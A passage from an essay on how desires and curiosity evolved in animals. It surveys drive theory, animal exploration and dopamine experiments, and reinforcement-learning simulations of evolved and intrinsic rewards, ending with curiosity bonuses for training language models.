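Spurrett draws only limited conclusions about animals from these programs, because programmers often give a chess program the exact position of every piece, whereas an animal has to recognise things for itself. Many of the programs also have no body, so he adds an argument about bodies. An animal built like a Swiss Army knife, with one limb for walking, another for scratching and another for putting food in its mouth, would be enormous, and most of its limbs would be idle most of the time. Real animals use the same limbs for many jobs, but a dog can't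 walk and scratch with the same leg at once. Something in the nervous system has to determine which job a limb does, and Spurrett thinks this is a natural place for preferences to develop.

An animal can put one behavior ahead of another without having preferences. Giant sea slugs will eat almost any animal matter, including other sea slugs' eggs. While laying their own eggs, they release a hormone that stops their mouths from moving, so they don't eat those eggs and don't have to rank egg-laying above eating.

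One could object that an animal must represent its situation to rank actions according to it, and so already has simple beliefs. Spurrett replies that a belief must be available when its cause is absent, as when an animal remembers water it can't see. An animal can respond to what is in front of it without this ability. This seems a reasonable use of the word, but it makes his conclusion depend partly on what we count as a belief.

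Evolution may not have followed a single order, and preferences might have come first in some lineages but not in others. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, asks whether the main inventions in the history of cognition fall into a natural sequence, given that evolution branches.

### Why animals do not want fitness

Fitness is an organism's expected reproductive success. Preferences may have evolved because they improved fitness, but animals can't detect it, so selection didn't make them want fitness itself. Any effect of a meal on a rat's number of grandchildren appears long after the meal, and the rat can't separate it from the effects of everything else it did. But the rat can taste sugar immediately, so selection could favour rats that wanted sweet things, as long as sweet things usually helped rats to survive.

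The same reasoning applies to sex, because an animal can want to mate without knowing that mating leads to offspring. It probably applies to status as well. An animal can notice which of its companions give way to it, and if high rank brings food and mates, animals that seek rank will tend to leave more offspring. But human concern about status also depends heavily on culture, so a purely biological explanation is likely to be incomplete.

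In *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, Schulz (2014) considers how closely wants and fitness should match. An animal that prefers to do what is biologically good for it is more likely to do so, so such preferences should spread if they are heritable. Schulz thinks this makes some correlation likely, but that it may be weak in species with culture, like ours, because a preference for what is popular or entertaining can spread even when it does nothing for reproduction. He also points out that selection works by small improvements on what already exists, so it need not produce the fittest possible trait. If that holds for wants too, animals could be stuck with a fairly good set when a much better one would require several changes at once.

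When the environment changes, a desire can persist even though the thing it responds to no longer brings the benefit that made the desire spread. Moths that approached light did well enough before there were candles, but now they can fly into the flames. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to foods that gave them energy, but it now also leads people to sweet drinks that contain none.

It is less clear whether the desire is mistaken. The blog post *Pleasure and Desire* argues that desires represent the adaptive value of the options, and so can be correct or incorrect, just as beliefs can. On this view, a craving for diet cola might be incorrect because it represents the drink as better for us than it is. But someone who is trying to lose weight and enjoys the taste gets exactly what she wanted, so the craving succeeds by her standard even though it fails to do what selection kept it for.

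Papineau's example of the male sex drive raises the same problem. He says its target is to impregnate the female, not just to lower some hormone level. He is surely right that a drive can be aimed at something outside the body. But if impregnation is the target, a man who uses contraception frustrates his own sex drive, even if he is satisfied. It seems better to say that the man wants sex, and that impregnation explains why the drive exists.

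Desires helped creatures reproduce, but only on average and in the conditions in which those desires evolved. A particular desire may do nothing for its owner's reproduction and still be a real desire. So a machine's goals could still be desires even if achieving them does not produce more machines.

### Whether these are untestable stories

In 1990 the biologist Richard Lewontin dismissed books on the evolution of human cognition as "a mixture of pure speculation and inventive stories". He allowed that some of the stories might be true, but he didn't see how anyone would find out. Desires leave no fossils, so the same complaint applies to accounts of how they evolved in other animals.

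Browne thinks Lewontin was too pessimistic, and offers Sterelny's work as a reason for hope. But he mostly argues that Sterelny's account is more believable than rival theories, which treat the human mind as a large collection of adaptations to life in the Pleistocene, and a more believable account may still be untestable. Spurrett describes his claim about the order of events as a "how possibly" scenario, one that shows how something could have happened, not that it did.

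The environmental complexity thesis is in a stronger position, because researchers can turn it into mathematics. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, compare an animal that responds to cues with one that does the same thing all the time. Their main illustration is a jellyfish that can either swim away from predators constantly or flee only when it senses one. In one of their cases, a predator is present a quarter of the time, and the payoffs are:

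- 40 for fleeing from a predator, and 0 for failing to flee;
- 7 for staying calm when there is no predator, and 0.33 for fleeing needlessly.

A jellyfish that always flees averages (¼ × 40) + (¾ × 0.33), or about 10.25. One that never made a mistake would average (¼ × 40) + (¾ × 7), or 15.25. One that never fled needlessly but missed half the predators would also average 10.25. It would be worse off overall than the jellyfish that always flees, because its sensors would use energy.

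The model supports the thesis because responding to cues is more likely to be beneficial when both kinds of mistake are harmful. It also predicts, less obviously, that if predators become deadlier, animals with good sensors should evolve better ones, while animals with poor sensors should lose them and return to constant defence. Biologists could look for this difference in related species. *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017) uses the thesis to identify, from their genomes, which bacteria are likely to behave in complex ways. Seth recommends using simulated agents to study a version of the thesis.

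These tests concern cognition in a very broad sense. The jellyfish needs only a detection system, so a successful prediction about jellyfish is little evidence about desires. The accounts of desire are harder to test because, on each of them, desires or preferences will evolve only where the advantages outweigh the disadvantages. If biologists find an animal without desires or preferences, a defender can always say that the disadvantages would have been too great. To avoid this, researchers would have to estimate the advantages and disadvantages *before* checking what the animal can do.

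Some findings would still count against each account. Schulz's would be hard to defend if animals with simple, unvarying lives relied on explicit goals as much as animals that face many different situations, or if a brain needed almost no resources to store a thousand separate connections.

Spurrett's account would be weakened if animals generally followed fixed priorities where trade-offs would serve them much better. The evidence mostly favours him, since very hungry animals often accept risks that well-fed ones avoid. His idea that preferences came before beliefs would be less plausible if some animals remembered and used a lot of information about their surroundings but could not rank actions by value. Sea slugs are consistent with his idea, because they can learn from rewards and nobody has yet found behaviour in them that requires stored beliefs to explain it.

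Sterelny's account would be weaker if animals well outside our lineage acted on the value of particular outcomes. Papineau describes a way to begin testing this. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food when a bell rings, then ring the bell when the rat isn't hungry. If it presses anyway, it has probably learned only a reflex. If it doesn't, its behaviour depends on whether it is motivated to get the food. Sterelny can still explain this by saying that the rat has a drive for that food, and he can add a drive for every other food it learns to work for. But each drive he has to add takes away some of the simplicity his account gains by leaving out desires.

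## What animal experiments show about wanting and curiosity

Psychologists were testing whether drives alone can explain behaviour long before Sterelny did. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace the word "drive" to Robert Woodworth, who took it from mechanics, where it means the energy that sets a machine moving. In 1918 Woodworth counted exploration among the things animals do by nature, but the best-known theory of drives did not treat it separately.

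### Hull's theory

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull argued that all behaviour serves bodily needs, either directly or through learning. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain the theory's main steps in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. If a rat has not eaten since yesterday, the lack of food produces a drive, hunger, which makes the rat active. If it turns left in a maze and finds food, eating reduces the drive, which strengthens the habit of turning left. If a white door regularly comes right before the food, the door becomes rewarding too, and the rat will learn new behaviour just to reach it. Hull called this secondary reinforcement.

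The theory makes the risky prediction that an animal will not work for something that neither meets a bodily need nor has ever signalled anything that does.

### Exploring for its own sake

*Animal Motivation* (Warden, 1931) reprints an experiment in which Henry Nissen gave 20 male rats the chance to explore a maze full of corners, wood shavings, blocks and corks. To reach it, they had to cross an electrified grid. The rats had plenty of food and water, and Nissen had kept them away from females for about 35 days, after which a male's sex drive is low. Each test lasted 20 minutes. Whenever a rat reached the maze, Nissen let it explore for 8 to 10 seconds and then put it back at the start.

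Warden's laboratory used the same grid to measure other drives, so we can compare the results:

| Rats | What lay beyond the grid | Average crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers | Their newborn litter | 22.4 |
| Thirsty females | Water | 19.7 |
| Hungry females | Food | 19.0 |
| Males with food and water at home | The maze | 6.0 |
| Males with water at home | Water | 3.7 |
| Males with food at home | Food | 2.7 |

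Bodily needs clearly mattered more than curiosity, and Warden called the scores for exploration extremely low. But the rats crossed to the maze more than twice as often as well-fed rats crossed to food. Nissen warned that the differences were not fully reliable, because individual rats varied so much. Of the 120 crossings to the maze, 48 came in the first five minutes and only 20 in the last five. The rats may have lost interest as the maze became familiar, although repeated shocks could also explain the decline.

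In a 1918 experiment without shocks, Karl Lashley ran 49 rats through a simple maze with one dead end and food as the reward. *Reinforcing Properties of Arousal* (Glickman, 1958) reports that 25 rats turned the right way the first time and got the food, but only 8 of them went the same way on the next run. If reward simply strengthened the turn that led to it, most of the 25 should have repeated that turn.

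Hull's theory could explain this if rats tire of a movement and avoid repeating it. Two psychologists tested this in the 1950s with a cross-shaped maze. A rat that starts from the south arm and turns right ends up in the east arm. If it then starts from the north, a left turn takes it back to the east arm and a right turn to the west arm. A rat tired of turning right would turn left and return to the east arm. Instead, the rats consistently went to the arm they had visited less recently, even though that meant repeating the turn.

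Harry Harlow's experiments with rhesus monkeys in 1950 are more famous. He and his colleagues gave the monkeys mechanical puzzles made of parts such as a pin, a hook and a hinged flap, with nothing hidden behind them. The monkeys learned to open the puzzles and worked at them for hours. Glickman adds that depriving the monkeys of food seemed to interfere with this learning.

In 1953 Robert Butler shut monkeys in a box with two small doors marked by cards of different colours. If a monkey pushed the door with the right colour, it could look out into the laboratory for 30 seconds. The monkeys learned which colour to choose for this reward alone. Moon (1961), in *Visual exploration as reinforcement of conditioned bar-pressing responses of monkeys*, used a similar reward for pressing a bar. Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance* reports that the sight of a toy train was a stronger incentive than the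 sight of a bowl of fruit. This is hard for Hull's theory to explain, because fruit had presumably relieved the monkeys' hunger many times and toy trains never had.

A defender of Hull could say that exploration had become rewarding because it had led to food in the past. Singh and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to connect exploring with food. Second, secondary rewards usually stop working unless the animal keeps finding them together with the primary reward, but the chance to explore keeps motivating animals even without that pairing.

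One can still save the theory by adding a drive for curiosity, as Daniel Berlyne did. Glickman reports that a committed follower of Hull could explain most of the findings in a similar way. But Dalbir Bindra objected that adding a separate drive for every reward only produces a long list of names. If we infer a drive to look through windows because monkeys look through them, the drive doesn't explain why they do it.

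The experiments also left the relation between curiosity and hunger unclear. John Dashiell observed that hungry rats put off eating until they had inspected a rearranged nest box, and in 1925 he reported that hungry rats explored a complicated maze more than well-fed ones. Later studies with simpler mazes found that hunger had no effect or reduced exploration. Hungry rats therefore prefer exploring to eating only under some conditions.

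### Habits and goals

Curiosity shows that motivation involves more than bodily needs. But a creature with desires must represent an outcome as something to bring about, and curiosity does not show that rats do this. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to test whether they do.

Researchers trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then injected the rats with a drug that made them ill, giving it to some after they ate the food they had worked for and to others after they ate the free food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced food. Those that had learned to dislike the food from the lever pressed the lever less than the others did.

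Pressing the lever produced nothing in this test, so the rats could not have learned during it that pressing now led to something nasty. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new attitude to the food. A general hunger drive can't explain the difference between the groups, because both were hungry. Even a separate drive for each food would have to use information about which action produces which food, so it would do much of what a desire does.

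Adams later found that rats given much more training kept pressing the lever even after the food had become repellent, apparently out of habit. So the same movement can come from a goal or from a habit, and we can't tell which just by watching the animal.

### Wanting without liking

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever to send a weak electric current into certain parts of their brains. This was another problem for Hull, because the current met no bodily need and the rats would work for it even when they had recently eaten. Many researchers concluded that the current must be pleasant, and later that dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in the effect, must produce pleasure.

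The neuroscientist Kent Berridge studied how rats' faces react to tastes. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and human infants react in similar ways. Berridge and Terry Robinson call the lip-licking a sign of "liking". In 1989 they and a colleague destroyed almost all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues.

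Two further experiments showed the reverse, an increase in wanting without an increase in liking. Stimulating the hypothalamus with electrodes made rats eat eagerly, but they showed no more liking for the food. Mice with a genetic change that raised their dopamine ran faster towards a sweet reward, yet their faces showed no extra enjoyment when they tasted it. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is mainly responsible for "wanting", by which they mean the process that makes a reward, or a cue for one, attractive and worth pursuing.

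Wanting in this sense is narrower than desire. It can make a rat approach and gnaw a metal lever because the lever has always appeared just before food, even though gnawing doesn't help the rat get the food. People can similarly feel drawn to a cigarette even after deciding not to smoke.

In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter bred mice that could not make dopamine. The mice seemed normal at birth and suckled, but after a couple of weeks they became very inactive and stopped eating and drinking enough to stay alive, although food was within reach. They died within about a month. When the experimenters injected them with L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, the mice moved about and ate for several hours.

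The mice may have wanted food but been unable to get to it, since people with Parkinson's disease, who also lack dopamine, have trouble moving. Palmiter's group partly addressed this possibility in a later experiment by giving some of the mice caffeine, which made them active enough to run a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. These mice performed poorly, but when they later received L-dopa, they ran to the correct arm almost at once. They must have learned where the food was while they had no dopamine, but they seem to have lacked the motivation to use what they knew.

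John Salamone offers another interpretation, based on how hard animals will work for a reward. Rats normally press a lever for food they prefer, even when ordinary food is nearby. With less dopamine in the relevant part of the brain, they eat the ordinary food instead. They are still hungry, but apparently less willing to make an effort. This is compatible with Berridge and Robinson's view if part of wanting something is being willing to work for it.

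### The reward prediction error

Another theory gives dopamine the job of teaching. On this view, dopamine neurons signal the same kind of error that the game-playing program DQN uses to correct its estimates. When the estimates concern situations and not actions, this reward prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) and V(s′) are the values of the previous and new situations, and r and γ are again the reward and the discount.

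Suppose a light comes on and a monkey gets juice a second later. The juice is worth 1, γ is 1 to keep the sums simple, and the monkey so far values the light at 0.6. It cannot predict when the light will appear, so the situation before the light has a value of 0. One trial goes as follows:

1. The light comes on. The error is 0 + 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, because things have suddenly got better.
2. The juice arrives. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.4, because the juice is better than the monkey expected.
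3. The monkey corrects the value of the light by half of the second error, which raises it from 0.6 to 0.8.

On the next trial the errors will be 0.8 at the light and 0.2 at the juice. After many trials they will approach 1 and 0. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error at that moment will be 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared this theory with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. When juice came without warning, the neurons fired a short burst. Once a cue reliably predicted the juice, they fired the burst at the cue, and their firing did not change when the juice came. When the cue appeared but the juice did not, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. Spurrett points out that this pattern makes little sense if dopamine signals pleasure, since juice should still be pleasant when a monkey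 expects it.

These recordings show only correlations, but in 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues ran a more direct test. If a rat already knows that one signal predicts sugar, it learns little about a second signal that appears alongside the first, because it already expects the sugar. The experimenters used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived. The rats then learned about the second signal, as if the sugar had been better than they expected.

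### Challenges to the error theory

The mice that learned a maze without dopamine suggest that some learning doesn't need dopamine, and that teaching isn't dopamine's only role. In 2013, Robinson and Berridge found another problem with the idea that dopamine only teaches. They taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea into their mouths, and the rats came to shrink from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt while craving it.

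A learner that relied only on stored values would have avoided the lever, because every experience with it had been bad. The rats' brains must have combined the memory of the salt with information about the new state of their bodies. Error-driven learning may explain how values change with experience, but it doesn't fully explain what an animal wants at a given moment.

More recent challenges concern what dopamine teaches:

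- **Causes of rewards.** Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues (2022) gave mice drops of sugar water at random times. As the mice learned that the place supplied sugar, the drops should have become less surprising and the dopamine response should not have grown, but it did. The team proposed that animals look back from an important event to find what usually comes before it, and that dopamine helps them learn such causes.
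- **The speed of learning.** Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman (2023) followed mice that were learning a simple task from scratch. Their results fitted a model in which dopamine controls how much an animal learns from an experience, while other signals supply the error.
- **Repeated actions.** Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) studied a region at the back of the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons. Dopamine there reflected how far an action differed from the one the mouse usually took, whether or not a reward followed. Such a signal could build habits without involving value at all.

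Some researchers still defend the error theory. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues (2022) found that, as mice learned, the dopamine response moved gradually from the reward back to the cue, as the formula predicts. Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025) argued that the theory can also explain findings that seem to favour learning about causes, if it assumes a realistic account of how mice divide time into situations.

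Dopamine probably does different things in different parts of the brain. Researchers disagree mostly about how animals learn what to pursue, and none of these results supports the old idea that dopamine is simply pleasure. The disagreement is a reason to be careful about saying that reinforcement learners work just as brains do.

### Paying for useless information

Harlow's monkeys gave up only time and effort to work on their puzzles. More recent experiments measure curiosity by what animals will give up for information they can't use.

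Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall (2010) let pigeons choose between two options. The first led to food 20% of the time, and a coloured light signalled immediately whether food was coming. The second led to food 50% of the time, but the colour of its light did not predict whether food was coming. The wait was the same for both, and once a pigeon had chosen, it could not change the result. The pigeons chose the first option more than 90% of the time, even though it gave them less than half as much food.

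Monkeys also like to know in advance what reward they will get. Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka (2009) let two monkeys choose whether to see a symbol that revealed, a couple of seconds early, whether they were about to get a lot of water or a little. The choice did not change the amount of water, yet the monkeys soon preferred the informative symbol. The same dopamine neurons that responded to signs of more water also responded to signs that information was coming. In 2015 Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Bromberg-Martin found that monkeys would accept less water in exchange for learning the outcome of a gamble early.

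This may not have been curiosity. The pigeons might have chosen less food simply because they liked the light that meant food was certain and ignored the light that meant none was coming. The first light would then be a secondary reward, much like Hull's white door. Rats in a similar experiment usually chose the option with more food, so the pigeons' behaviour may not be typical.

But the appeal of good news cannot fully explain curiosity. Glickman describes how Darwin put a live snake in a loosely closed paper bag in the monkey house at London's Zoological Gardens. Monkeys are terrified of snakes, but one after another they came to peep into the bag. In a 2021 experiment, Ahmad Jezzini and colleagues found that monkeys' attitudes to advance information about unpleasant events were separable from their attitudes to information about rewards. So an animal may have several reasons for wanting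 to know something.

Marco Vasconcelos, Tiago Monteiro and Alex Kacelnik found that starlings showed a preference like the pigeons' and suggested why it might have evolved. In the wild, a bird that learns early that a hunt has failed can look for food elsewhere. In the experiment it has to wait, so the information is useless, but the preference remains. This fits Singh and colleagues' view that exploration may be rewarding in itself because it helped earlier animals find food and escape danger.

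### Whether wanting needs feeling or a living body

These experiments establish that motivation is a distinct control system. A mouse can know where food is and still not go to it, and changing an animal's dopamine can change how hard it works for food without changing its reactions to the taste. The system is also at least partly innate. Animals learn which lever or symbol matters, but they find some things rewarding from the start, and novelty seems to be one of them.

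The experiments don't show that this system can work without feeling, because "liking" in Berridge's sense is only a measured reaction. Rats still lick their lips at sugar after surgeons have disconnected the higher parts of their brains, so the reaction may occur without any conscious pleasure. And an animal that wants something without liking it might still feel a craving. Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger came closer to a test in 2005, when they showed people happy faces too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty participants then poured and drank more of a soft drink but reported no change in mood. This suggests that motivation can change without a noticeable change in feeling. But the participants were conscious and already thirsty, so the result doesn't show that a being with no feelings could want a drink.

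The mice without dopamine are also relevant to the dispute over what a desire is. Palmiter's group found that these mice still preferred sugar water to plain water when they drank. On the pleasure theory, a starving mouse may desire the food beside it, but if a desire is a disposition to act, the mouse hardly desires it. Many people would probably say that the mouse has lost its desire to eat, which counts against the pleasure theory. A defender of that theory can reply that the mouse has lost only the ability to act on its desire.

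Whether such a system must be biological is harder to test, because every subject in these experiments was alive. The idea of a prediction error came partly from computer science, and a program can calculate one as well as a brain can. But the formula takes the reward r as given. Singh and colleagues point out that food itself is not a reward signal, and that an animal's brain produces the signal from information about its body and surroundings. Fruit is worth less to a monkey that has just eaten, and the salty lever's appeal to the rats changed when their bodies needed salt.

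In most programs, unlike in animals, a programmer decides what counts as a reward. This difference may matter if real wanting has to depend on the creature's own needs. Experimenters can't test this by removing a rat's living body while keeping its motivation running, but programmers can approach the question by giving a machine needs of its own or letting its rewards evolve.

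## Simulations that evolve rewards or build in curiosity and needs

A programmer who writes a reward function usually has a task in mind, such as winning a game. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function natural selection would favor for a simple simulated creature. The best ones rewarded things that did not directly benefit the creature. Other researchers have skipped evolution and programmed curiosity or bodily needs directly.

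### The best reward function

The framework separates fitness, a score for an agent's whole life, from reward. The agent learns only from reward and never receives its fitness score.

To measure how good a reward function is, Singh and colleagues:

1. draw an environment at random from a set of similar ones;
2. put in an agent that has learned nothing yet, and let it learn from that reward function for the rest of its life;
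3. work out the fitness of the life it led;
4. repeat this many times and take the average.

The optimal reward function, r*, is the one with the highest average:

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one agent's life, which depends on its environment and the reward function it learned from. F(h) is the fitness of that life, E is the average over environments, and "arg max" gives the reward function with the highest average fitness.

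Every agent has the same reward function in every environment, so the function can reflect only what the environments have in common. For example, the function might make drinking rewarding, but each agent has to learn where the water is.

The obvious candidate for r* is a function that rewards whatever adds to fitness and nothing else. Singh and colleagues found better ones.

### Thirst in a world where only food counts

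In their main example, the agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and these corners differ from one agent's life to the next. Eating ends the agent's hunger for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so the agent can't just stay beside the food.

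A reward function in this world assigns a number to each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such functions on agents that lived for 75,000 steps. The best one was:

| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Just fed, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Just fed, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more reward at each step if it is also thirsty. (The two lower rows show the opposite, but agents are so rarely in those states that Singh and colleagues disregard them.) A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps on average, so it saves the agent roughly 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 in reward, while a meal adds about 0.5. The agent therefore gets nearly as much reward from a drink as from a meal, although only the meal counts towards fitness.

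An agent rewarded only for eating could still learn to drink, because drinking makes meals possible. But it would have to learn this by working backwards from the meals, as DQN did with the chest, and that would use up part of its life. With a thirst penalty, it learns sooner. The negative rewards probably also encourage exploration. The agent's first estimates are all close to zero, so if nearly everything it does brings a small loss, actions it has not tried look better than those it has.

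The reward functions that beat the best purely fitness-based function all penalised thirst, and the size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some functions kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but the agent then ate too little.

In this experiment, Singh and colleagues tested every function on a list rather than evolving new ones. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) came closer to evolution by letting small programs that calculate rewards vary and compete over many generations in the same grid world. The winners achieved higher fitness than the best function on the list. When Niekum gave the programs some random numbers as distractions, progress slowed only slightly.

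The idea of evolving rewards is older than either study. Ackley and Littman (1991) asked whether creatures could learn if natural selection were their only feedback. Their simulated creatures inherited a way of evaluating their situation and learned from those evaluations during their lives. Populations that both evolved and learned did better than populations that did only one. Ackley and Littman ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. *Learning and evolution* cites this work for the idea that evolution can produce creatures that generate their own reward signals from what they sense.

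These simulations support the evolutionary argument's claim that selection can favour creatures that pursue something useful without knowing why it is useful. The agent in the grid goes to the water but doesn't represent the ultimate reason for going, which is that agents that drink can eat. The simulations also count against the claim that only living things can acquire such a motive, at least if we describe the motive by what it does.

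The agent may not actually want the water. Like the model-free learners that Spurrett discusses, it has preferences but does not represent goals. Its thirst is a switch that blocks one action, and the results would be the same if the programmers had labelled the switch "jammed" instead of "thirst". The agent also has little at stake, since it lives for 75,000 steps whether or not it eats.

### Playing with empty boxes

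In their second experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box normally contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it then. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness again comes only from eating. This time they had about 54,000 reward functions to test.

In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no agent could gain any fitness until halfway through. The best reward function still encouraged opening boxes, by giving a hungry agent −0.01 when one of the boxes was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents that learned from this function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and when food appeared they immediately collected it at close to their full rate. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start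 learning about the boxes then.

The result held even when there was food from the start. The best reward function still gave a hungry agent a positive reward, 0.1 or 0.2, for having a box half-open. Agents with this function foraged better than those with the best fitness-based function because they ran back and forth between the boxes, while the others mostly waited beside one. Running back and forth usually gets more food, since an open box takes ten steps on average to close, which is longer than the average walk to the other box.

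In a further experiment, which Singh and colleagues published in 2010, the agent is drawn as a bird and searches three dead-end corridors for a worm that it can't see until it reaches the worm's location. After it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. This time the agent has a model of its world, but a poor one that predicts the worm's location only from what the agent can currently see. The model therefore predicts food in places where the agent has found it before.

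The reward function had two parts, one for eating and one for variety:

reward = a × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. If it did so one step ago, the variety part is b × 0. If it did so ten steps ago, it is b × 0.9. The best weights were a = 0.147 and b = 0.989, so variety counted almost seven times as much as food. Over 10,000 steps, the agents ate:

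| What the agent gets reward for | Average number of worms |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating and variety, with the best weights | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for food usually got stuck searching where its model wrongly predicted a worm, and did far worse than one that wandered at random. The reward for variety kept the agent moving through all three corridors, although it did not correct the model.

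Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a bad model. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue similarly that a creature does better if it values eating and sex as well as descendants, unless it fully understands how the world works, in which case it would do best to want only descendants.

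### Whether play differs in kind from eating

Psychologists distinguish doing something for its own sake from doing it for a separate payoff. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis reject two simple ways to apply this distinction to reward signals. The first defines intrinsic rewards as those that come from inside the agent, but all of an animal's reward signals do. The second defines them as learned rewards, but the objections to Hull's account of exploration apply here too.

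The 2010 paper concludes that the difference is one of degree. Sex is closely connected with leaving descendants and childhood play only distantly, but neither is the same as leaving descendants. Selection made both rewarding because both helped animals reproduce.

This is convincing as an ultimate explanation, but "for its own sake" describes what motivates a creature now. By that standard, an agent opening empty boxes is already at the intrinsic end of the scale, because there is no food to get and the reward function favours the half-open box itself. So the simulation explains why selection would favour a motive to play. It doesn't show that the agent enjoys playing, because the experimenters only gave it a reward of −0.01 instead of −0.05.

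### Curiosity by design, and the noisy television

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving reinforcement learners a form of curiosity. The programmer writes a second reward and adds it to the one for the task:

r = rᵉ + βrⁱ

Here rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, such as points in a game, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. In early versions, the agent predicted what it would observe next, and rⁱ was the size of its error. This encouraged the agent to go where its predictions were poor.

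Curiosity can help a great deal when rewards are sparse. If an agent in a large maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 everywhere else, it will seldom find the exit by moving at random, so for a long time it has nothing to learn from. Curiosity gives it something to learn from in the meantime.

However, some things are unpredictable and always will be. Suppose the maze contains an unfamiliar door and a television showing random static. The agent's errors over four visits to each might look like this:

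| | 1st visit | 2nd visit | 3rd visit | 4th visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at the door | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Error at the television | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Improvement at the door | – | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Improvement at the television | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is the agent's prediction error, the agent gets 8 every time it visits the television and may stay there indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Schmidhuber's solution was to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead. The agent then gets no reward from the television, which it cannot learn to predict, and less and less from the door as it learns how the door works, so it moves on from both.

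Improvement is hard to measure because errors vary by chance. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses two neural networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large an error the first would have made before its latest round of learning. The reward is the difference between this predicted old error and the actual new one, both on a logarithmic scale.

They tested the method on Atari games in which doing nothing replaced the screen with a random photograph, so the agent could bring up new images whenever it chose. In Space Invaders, the strongest competing method scored zero when the photographs were available, while theirs lost only 3.9% of its score. They also tried Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long series of correct moves before the player scores. Their agent earned a meaningful score within 20 million steps, whereas a well-known curiosity method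 from 2018 needed about 50 million.

Agents that resist noise may explore less when there is none. In a simple driving task without noise, the experimenters' noise-resistant agent explored 76.5% of the possible situations, while an agent using a curiosity method from 2017 explored 90.9%. When they added an action that produced random observations, the noise-resistant agent explored 67.0% and the other agent 12.8%.

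Hou and colleagues took the idea partly from evidence that people monitor their own learning progress when they explore. It also fits the behavior of Nissen's rats, which crossed to the maze less often over time, although the shocks may explain that too. These programs therefore have much in common with a curious animal in function. If rⁱ is the only reward, the agent explores without any separate reward, which is what psychologists mean by intrinsic motivation. The programmer may add rⁱ to get a high score in Montezuma's Revenge, but that is the programmer's purpose, just as selling tickets was the circus trainer's purpose in feeding the seal.

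We know only that the agent's reward stays high in front of the television, although people describe the agent as transfixed. If a person stared at static for hours, we might suspect they were fascinated or ill, because of what else we know about people. We have no such background knowledge about the agent, and better scores on Atari games would not give us any.

### Curiosity rewards for language models

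Developers who train language models on mathematics face the same problem of sparse rewards, because a checker marks only the final answer right or wrong, not the many steps before it. Models also tend to settle too early on one way of answering. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists rewards for novelty and curiosity among the ways to keep a model exploring.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, a method whose initials stand for "curiosity-driven exploration", give the model a bonus for answers that it was unlikely to produce:

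B = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

T is the number of words or word fragments in the answer, and each p is the probability the model gave to one of them just before choosing it. B is about 0.11 if every probability was 0.9, and about 0.69 if every one was 0.5. A model could collect this bonus by writing gibberish, so the method caps it at a fixed fraction of the reward for the answer itself and reduces its weight as training goes on. Training then rewards unusual answers most among the correct ones and penalizes the wrong answers the model was most confident about.

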